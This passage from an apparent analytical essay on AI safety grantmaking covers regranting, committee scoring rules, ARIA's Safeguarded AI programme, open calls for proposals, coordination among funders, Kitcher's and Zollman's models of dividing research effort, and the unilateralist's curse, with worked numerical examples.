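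A recommender from the earlier round, which gave out $9.6 million, thought the procedure rewarded applicants for asking for a lot. By default, the curves for the value of further funding fell in a straight line from the first useful dollar to the last. If an applicant could plausibly spend $1 million, further funding would still look half as valuable after $500,000 as at the start. If an applicant asked for only $100,000, further funding would look worthless once it had received that amount, so it would probably get less. The recommender also found that there was more money than good applications, so being good enough to fund mattered more than being excellent.

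These problems come from the evaluators' inputs, and no formula can fix them. The fund could ask applicants what they would do at three fixed levels of funding, and give recommenders more freedom in drawing the curves, as it was already planning to do. Recommenders also had to judge many organisations in a few meetings and whatever hours they could spare, and an elegant algorithm can make such quick impressions look more exact than they are.

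### Giving individuals their own budgets

Regranting means giving someone money to pass on as they think best. Levine recommends something similar when a foundation faces many small grants of the same kind. The foundation can make one larger grant to a group that knows, for example, five people in five states, and let that group choose instead of investigating each person itself.

The Survival and Flourishing Fund uses regranting for speed. Its "Speculators" are individuals with budgets for quick grants. Most recipients get the money within a month of approval, whereas a full S-process round takes six to eight months. An applicant normally needs one of these grants, which a single Speculator can approve, to qualify for the full round.

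The 2025 results allow a rough check on these quick decisions. Speculators had already awarded about $7.7 million to organisations that the full round went on to support. In some cases they had given more than the recommenders later thought right, and the excess totalled $590,000, or 8% of that money. The Center for AI Safety, for example, had received $434,000, but the recommenders settled on $289,000. These figures are only limited evidence that the Speculators are reliable, because they leave out organisations that got a quick grant and no later recommendation. The recommenders also knew that a Speculator had already approved each applicant, which may have influenced them.

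Regranting has the same risk as a one-approval rule with a large committee. If ten people can each fund a project alone, a harmful project can get funded even if only the most careless of them approves it. A funder can let regrantors act alone on ordinary research but require a second signature for riskier work, such as research that might reveal how to defeat a safeguard.

The Long-Term Future Fund instead gives its managers a shared budget. One manager usually investigates an application, the others then score it, typically from −5 to +5, and the fund compares the average with a funding threshold. Suppose there are four managers and the threshold is 2.5. Two scores of 5 and two of 0 are just enough, so two enthusiastic managers can get a project funded when the other two are neutral. Four scores of 2 aren't enough, even though every manager mildly likes the project. If three managers give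 5, the fourth can't block the grant, because even a score of −5 leaves the average at 2.5.

In July 2021, the fund had five managers, including one guest, and reported 18 grants worth $982,469. It had also stopped working in rounds and would take applications at any time (Bergal, Habryka and colleagues, *July 2021*). This shortens the wait for applicants, but managers can no longer compare a proposal with all its rivals, so they have to guess whether better ones will arrive later. They can make that guess in advance by setting a fixed bar that every proposal must meet.

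### Programmes built on one person's thesis

Some funders choose a person before choosing any projects, and let that person define the programme. The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British public funder, works this way. Its £59 million Safeguarded AI programme grew out of a thesis by its first programme director, David Dalrymple. He proposed that researchers build a mathematical model of the part of the world an AI system will act in, and write down precisely what counts as safe. The AI would then have to supply a proof that its actions stay within those limits, and a simpler program could check the proof.

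An ordinary grant committee would struggle to build such a programme. The model, the safety specification and the proof checker are of little use without one another, so somebody has to fund all three and make sure they fit together. A committee that judged each proposal separately might fund only two of the three. The director can also redesign or stop a project without persuading a panel.

The drawback is that every grant depends on the same thesis. If nobody can model the relevant parts of the world accurately enough, most of the work funded by the £59 million will fail together, though some of the mathematics and software may find other uses. ARPA-E's directors overruled their outside reviewers about half the time without getting clearly worse results, which is some evidence that informed individuals can be trusted to choose projects. But they were choosing among energy technology proposals,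 and nobody has tested whether directors are good at choosing whole theses.

A public agency or large foundation can reduce this risk by backing several directors who disagree. Each director can then pursue one idea properly, while the funder as a whole spreads its money. The funder needs to choose directors for their differing views and not ask them to compromise with one another.

### Open calls for proposals

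In a call for proposals, a funder uses its own view to decide what kinds of work it wants, and researchers use their knowledge to suggest specific projects. Cotra's call for benchmarks was narrow, while two large calls in 2025 were much broader.

Open Philanthropy launched a call for technical safety proposals in February 2025. It expected to spend about $40 million over five months, and more if the applications were good enough. The call listed 21 areas, ranging from adversarial testing to theory, and starred the foundation's favourites. Applicants first sent a short expression of interest, so a researcher with an unusual idea could find out with little effort whether a full proposal was worth writing. The foundation's technical safety grants more than tripled in 2025, but that year's total includes grants made outside the call.

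The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, launched its Alignment Project in July 2025 with £15 million. It invited applications from machine learning and from fields such as economics, cognitive science and theoretical computer science, and offered grants of up to £1 million. Governments, companies and foundations contributed. By February 2026, the project had about £27 million and had announced around 60 grants in eight countries. If all the money went to those grants, they would average about £450,000.

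The two calls spread money in different ways. Open Philanthropy listed problems that safety researchers already recognised and starred the ones it preferred, so applicants were likely to move towards those. The Alignment Project tried to bring in people who had never worked on AI safety, whose mistakes are less likely to match those of existing researchers. But newcomers may spend much of a first grant learning what others have already tried.

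In open calls, funders also usually reject a good idea if it comes from the wrong person, because an applicant has to identify a neglected problem, design a project to solve it and be the right person to carry it out. The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, separates these tasks in its Launch Sequence. People can propose projects they don't intend to run, and the institute pays $10,000 for a proposal it publishes and $1,000 for an idea. It then helps look for donors and someone to lead the project.

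The programme officer could do the same on a smaller scale. If she thinks that human judges are the main uncertainty in debate, she can ask several researchers how they would test the judges, choose the best design, and only then look for the best team. A reviewer who doubts the debate laboratory might still think the experiment is worth running.

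## How do other funders change the answer?

Diminishing returns depend on a research direction's total funding from all sources, so a funder should try to balance the whole field's spending, not just its own.

Suppose other funders have already put $80 million into A, $10 million into B and $10 million into C. A new funder has $20 million and credences of 50%, 30% and 20%. It expects logarithmic returns, under which the best division matches the credences. The field will have $120 million, so ideally A would get $60 million, B $36 million and C $24 million. A already has more than that, and the new funder can't take money out, so it should give A nothing. B and C will then have $40 million between them. Splitting that in the ratio 30:20 means $24 million for B and $16 million for C, so the new funder should give B $14 million and C $6 million.

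The new funder gives nothing to A, the direction it thinks most likely to work. A already has two thirds of the field's final total, so the funder would add to it only if its credence in A were above two thirds.

The next table shows how much the choice matters if the useful direction could cost anything from $1 million to $10 billion to complete, as in Cotton-Barratt's model.

| New funder's grants to A/B/C, in millions | Chance of success |
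|---|---|
| Nothing | 36.3% |
| 20/0/0 | 37.5% |
| 10/6/4 | 39.2% |
| 0/20/0 | 39.9% |
| 0/14/6 | 40.2% |

The funder would get about three quarters of the possible gain if it ignored everyone else and divided its own budget 50/30/20, but less than a third if it backed its favourite.

These results assume logarithmic returns. With the gentler curves used earlier, the answer depends on how much money a direction can absorb before returns fall off.

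| The next dollar is half as good after | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10M | $0 | $16M | $4M |
| $50M | $1.25M | $18.75M | $0 |
| $150M | $20M | $0 | $0 |

So the new funder needs to know whether A's $80 million has used up the good opportunities there. If returns are constant, it should give everything to A regardless of what others have given. Thresholds can also matter. If each direction achieves nothing until it has $30 million, the new funder can get B started by adding $20 million, but would achieve nothing by splitting the money between B and C.

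The other funders' choices may also be evidence about A. If the new funder moved its credences halfway to 80%, 10% and 10%, they would become 65%, 20% and 15%. With logarithmic returns, it would still give nothing to A, about $13 million to B and $7 million to C. It would give A most of its money only if it deferred almost completely.

### Small donors and the largest funder

The decision is easier for a donor with $50,000, who should give everything to B. Before the new funder arrives, the next dollar does nearly five times as much good in B as in A, and 1.5 times as much as in C. Anyone with less than $5 million should also give everything to B, because its advantage over C disappears only after it receives another $5 million.

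Donors who reason this way at the same time can overshoot. If 100 donors with $200,000 each read the same figures and all choose B, it gets $20 million and C gets nothing. They could avoid this by giving through a shared fund, or by giving one after another and publishing each gift. If they can't coordinate, each could choose at random, with a 70% chance of B and a 30% chance of C, so that B would get about $14 million and C about $6 million.

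A dominant funder has to spread its money even if it has the same beliefs as the small donors. Suppose it has $100 million, and everyone else has put $20 million into A. The ideal totals for A, B and C are again $60 million, $36 million and $24 million, so it should give A $40 million, B $36 million and C $24 million. If it leaves C out, C gets nothing. Coefficient Giving is in roughly this position, since it accounts for over half the money that Manifund expected AI safety funders to give in 2026.

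So far the other funders have kept their grants unchanged. Suppose instead that the original $100 million belongs to one funder with credences of 80%, 10% and 10% in A, B and C, who adjusts its grants in response to the newcomer's. Once the newcomer has given B $14 million and C $6 million, the large funder thinks B has more than enough. It withdraws its $10 million from B, cuts its grants to C and moves the money to A. The field ends up with about $94 million in A, $14 million in B and $12 million in C. The newcomer's $20 million has therefore raised A's funding by about $14 million, even though none of it went to A directly.

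The newcomer would do better to give B the full $20 million, because the large funder can withdraw only the $10 million it had there. The newcomer could also agree with the large funder beforehand on how to divide the funding, or support work that the large funder won't pay for. For example, a member of Open Philanthropy's AI governance team reported that Good Ventures, Open Philanthropy's main funder, did not consider itself the right funder for some kinds of right-of-centre AI policy advocacy. Another donor who paid for such work would displace little of Good Ventures' money.

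Coefficient Giving wants more philanthropists to enter the field. It offers to build them portfolios of recommended grants suited to their interests, help them evaluate projects and help them find others to share the cost. This saves new donors a lot of work. But if ten donors all rely on the same advisers, the field gains money without gaining many more independent judgements about how to spend it.

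### How a dominant funder's view spreads

Researchers move towards work that is funded. Suppose 50 of a field's 100 researchers work on A, and each year a fifth of those not yet working on A switch to it because that is where the jobs are. After five years, about 84 work on A, even if no experimental result supports it. Many of them will come to believe in A, and they will teach the subject to newcomers.

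If the dominant funder then surveys the field, it will find much more support for A than before. It may become more confident in A, give it more money and attract still more researchers. But that support is evidence for A only if researchers would have been less likely to favor A had it been a poor direction. If they would have followed the money anyway, the funder learns almost nothing from their support.

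A funder can reduce this problem by recording experts' views before it announces a programme. Later, it can pay particular attention to researchers who gave up secure jobs in A after seeing its results.

One critic of Open Philanthropy's technical grants thought that the foundation funded too little mathematics and technical philosophy, and that other donors might wrongly assume it had technical research covered. The critic thought jobs had already pulled people away from theoretical work. The critic also believed the foundation was relying on a plan to build AI systems of roughly human ability, align them well enough to be useful, and have them solve the harder problem of aligning superintelligence. In the critic's view, people can't safely ask an AI to do this until they understand the problem much better, which requires more theoretical work.

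The critic also thought that shallow alignment methods make AI systems more useful and so bring dangerous systems closer, which could make the foundation's AI safety grants harmful overall. This much bigger claim needs an estimate of how much the grants speed up AI, which the critic did not give. As evidence that funding distorts people's choices, the critic mentioned promising people who worked on things they thought wouldn't matter because the jobs were there. Two had more or less burned out. These cases show that the problem can happen, but not how common it is.

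The foundation's closest published reply is about disagreement in general. Berger and Oehlsen write that in its early years the foundation gave grantees a lot of freedom and funded many who disagreed about the risks and the remedies, which they call "a feature of our approach, not a bug". The foundation also held an essay contest on AI risk and gave the top prize to a paper that strongly challenged its thinking.

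Funding people who disagree doesn't guarantee that theory gets enough money. Berger and Oehlsen's list of valuable technical work includes training methods, control, interpretability, resistance to attacks and information security, but no purely theoretical research. But the foundation included theory in its 2025 call for proposals and had earlier given millions to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute.

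A member of Open Philanthropy's governance team gave a more direct reply to a similar complaint about right-of-centre policy work, saying that millions of dollars were available but that the team had found few promising opportunities despite years of searching. A critic answered that the foundation never met most of the people who could do good work, partly because of its own earlier choices. The same could be true of theory, since few people will be ready to propose a kind of research that nobody has funded for several years. A funder that wants to know whether good theorists exist may have to offer several years of salary before it sees many applications.

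### Why a field should pursue more than one idea

Philosophers of science have studied why a community might want some members to work on ideas that everyone considers less promising. Kitcher (1990), in *The Division of Cognitive Labor*, imagines that the evidence favours one chemical theory over another by 51% to 49%. If every chemist works on the better-supported theory, nobody develops the other, although it is almost as likely to be right. Someone who could assign the chemists would prefer to divide them between the two theories.

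Kitcher works this out for chemists trying to find the structure of a molecule by two methods. If n chemists use a method, their chance of success is

p × (1 − e^(−kn)),

where p is the chance with unlimited effort, and k measures how quickly extra people help. He assumes that at most one method will work. With N chemists in total, the best number to assign to method 1 is

n = (kN + ln p₁ − ln p₂) / 2k.

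Suppose there are 100 chemists, p is 50% for method 1 and 30% for method 2, and k is 0.1, so seven people are enough to achieve half of what a method can offer.

| How chemists choose | Method 1 | Method 2 | Chance that somebody succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone uses the better method | 100 | 0 | 50.0% |
| Everyone tries to win a prize | 63 | 37 | 79.2% |
| The best division | 53 | 47 | 79.5% |

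In the second row, everyone using the successful method has an equal chance of winning the prize. Once method 1 is crowded, an ambitious chemist has a better chance with method 2. Kitcher found, surprisingly, that a community of people who want fame can do better than one whose members each choose the method most likely to give the right answer.

Ambition works less well when a method achieves little until many people use it. A chemist who switches to it alone gains nothing, so a large community can get stuck with everyone using method 1. Kitcher's remedy is a laboratory director who can move a whole team at once. A large funder can do the same by paying for several teams in a neglected direction, where a single grant might fail.

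One of Kitcher's historical examples is continental drift. In the 1920s and 1930s, geophysicists seemed to have shown that no force could move the continents, but Alexander du Toit and a few others kept developing the theory. Kitcher thinks geology was better off because they did, even if the evidence at the time was against them. Similarly, a funder can doubt that agent foundations research will succeed and still want somebody to do it.

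Kitcher's model relies on prizes to attract people to neglected methods, but this works only if everyone can recognise a success, which is often impossible in AI safety. He also assumes that scientists can judge each method's chances and know how many people use it, which he admits is an idealisation. *Division of Cognitive Labor*, the philosopher Michael Weisberg's project page, describes an alternative model in which scientists explore a landscape of approaches and learn how good each one is as they go. Other critics found that the usual conclusions from models like Kitcher's can fail when scientists judge theories by several different standards.

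### Keeping alternatives alive for long enough

The philosopher Kevin Zollman asked how long a community should keep exploring. *In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?* (Rosenstock, O'Connor and Bruner, 2016) explains his simplest model with a medical example. Doctors know that an old drug works half the time but don't know whether a new one is slightly better or slightly worse. Each doctor prescribes whichever drug seems better, shares the results with some colleagues and updates their beliefs. If early bad luck convinces everyone that the new drug is worse, nobody prescribes it again, so nobody discovers the mistake.

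In Zollman's model, doctors who shared results with fewer colleagues learned more slowly but were more likely to settle on the better drug, because some kept trying it after others had given up. He argued that a community needs "transient diversity", in which people test the alternatives long enough to learn which is best and then agree. Too much diversity was also harmful, since doctors who both shared little and held very strong initial beliefs often failed to agree at all.

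Zollman's historical example was stomach ulcers. A 1954 study of more than 1,000 patients found no bacteria living in the stomach, because the researcher had used a stain that does not show them well. On Zollman's account, most scientists then dropped the idea that bacteria cause ulcers, and it got little serious attention until the late 1970s. The idea proved right, and Robin Warren and Barry Marshall won a Nobel Prize for their work on it in 2005. But a later analysis of the medical literature disputes that too much sharing of information caused the delay.

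Rosenstock and colleagues reran Zollman's model with different settings. Zollman had assumed the new drug worked 50.1% of the time and the old one 50%. When they raised the new drug's rate to 51%, with six doctors each treating 1,000 patients a round, sharing less improved the chance of choosing the better drug by only about two percentage points. At 53%, it made practically no difference. The benefit was larger when doctors treated fewer patients each round, so sharing less helps mainly when learning is very hard.

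AI safety may well be that hard, since experiments are few and their results can be difficult to interpret. But Rosenstock and colleagues point out that communities usually can't tell which situation they are in, and that there are always better ways to improve research than cutting communication. They found the value of transient diversity itself much more reliable. *Maintaining Transient Diversity Is a General Principle for Improving Collective Problem Solving* also argues that many things that help teams solve problems work by keeping different solutions under consideration for longer.

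A dominant funder can keep research on alternatives going without hiding anyone's results. It could pay one team to work on C for five years, with all findings published and the criteria for failure agreed in advance. If it withdraws all its money from C after one disappointing experiment, other funders may be unable to find out whether the experiment was misleading.

### The unilateralist's curse

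When several funders decide independently, a project needs approval from only one of them. A good but unpopular project is therefore more likely to be funded than it would be with a single funder, but so is a harmful one. *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) calls the second effect the unilateralist's curse. It arises when any one of several people can go ahead with something that affects everybody. Even if they all mean well, the most optimistic person decides whether it happens, and that person is likely to have overestimated the benefits.

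One of their examples is Thomas Austin, a landowner who brought a dozen or two rabbits to Australia in 1859 because he thought they could do little harm. Many others could have done the same but hadn't. The rabbits multiplied and destroyed large areas of farmland. An AI safety funder might face a similar choice about publishing a way to defeat safeguards, which could help developers fix them or help criminals get past them.

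In the paper's model, each of N funders estimates a project's true value V with an independent random error, and supports it if the estimate is above zero. If F(x) is the probability that an error is below x, then

chance that at least one funder supports it = 1 − F(−V)^N.

Suppose funders' errors in estimating a project's value follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. A harmful project with a true value of −1 then has a 16% chance of getting money if there is one funder and a 50% chance if there are four. With thirteen funders, the number on Manifund's list, the chance would be 89% if each could pay for the whole project and judged it independently.

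Bostrom and colleagues propose a principle of conformity, under which people in this position become less willing to act alone. They can first share their evidence and reasoning. If they still disagree, or can't safely discuss the project, each can ask what the project would be worth if their own estimate were the highest. When true values are also typically about 1 unit from zero, each of two funders should support a project only if they estimate its value at 0.54 or more. With four funders, the threshold rises to 1.

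| Funders and the estimate they require | Harmful project (−1) gets money | Good project (+1) gets money |
|---|---|---|
| One funder, above 0 | 16% | 84% |
| Four funders, above 0 | 50% | 99.9% |
| Four funders, above 1 | 9% | 94% |

With the higher bar, four funders support fewer harmful projects and more good ones than a single funder would.

A funder can follow the principle without changing its mind. In *The Unilateralist's Curse*, an earlier version of the paper, Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas (2013) suggest the slogan "comply in action, defy in thought". The group could even let an arbitrarily chosen member decide, such as the tallest, since one person's errors are as likely to be too pessimistic as too optimistic. More sensibly, funders could follow laws or customs that already prevent people from acting alone, or agree that a majority must approve certain kinds of project.

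Even a very confident funder has reason to defer in such cases. Suppose half of the risky projects it sees are good and half are harmful, and it can tell them apart 95% of the time. Three other funders, each right 84% of the time, have independently judged a project harmful. If the confident funder thinks the project is good, the chance that the project is in fact good is about 11%.

The calculation changes if the other funders refused for a different reason. If they had no time to assess the application, or relied on the same adviser, their three refusals are weak evidence that the project is harmful. The funder should ask them why they refused before making the grant. One proposal is for a trusted third party to keep a record of rejected applications and put a cautious funder in touch with the people who turned a project down, which would protect applicants' privacy better than a list open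 to every funder.

Funders can also defer to each other too much. Bostrom and colleagues note that the unilateralist's curse works in reverse when any one person can block a good project, because the most pessimistic person then decides. Funders could create this problem by treating a single rejection from the largest foundation as final. *Issues with centralised grantmaking* includes the related argument that the curse is only one consideration against having many funders, and should be weighed against the good projects that a single funder would miss.

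*The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* goes further, arguing that people who acted without society's consent have mostly done good, and noting that Bostrom and colleagues concede that history doesn't clearly support their principle. This objection is a good reason not to apply the principle to ordinary research, where a mistaken grant wastes only the funder's money. It is less persuasive for a project that could cause serious and irreversible harm, since a good project can usually wait while other funders review it.
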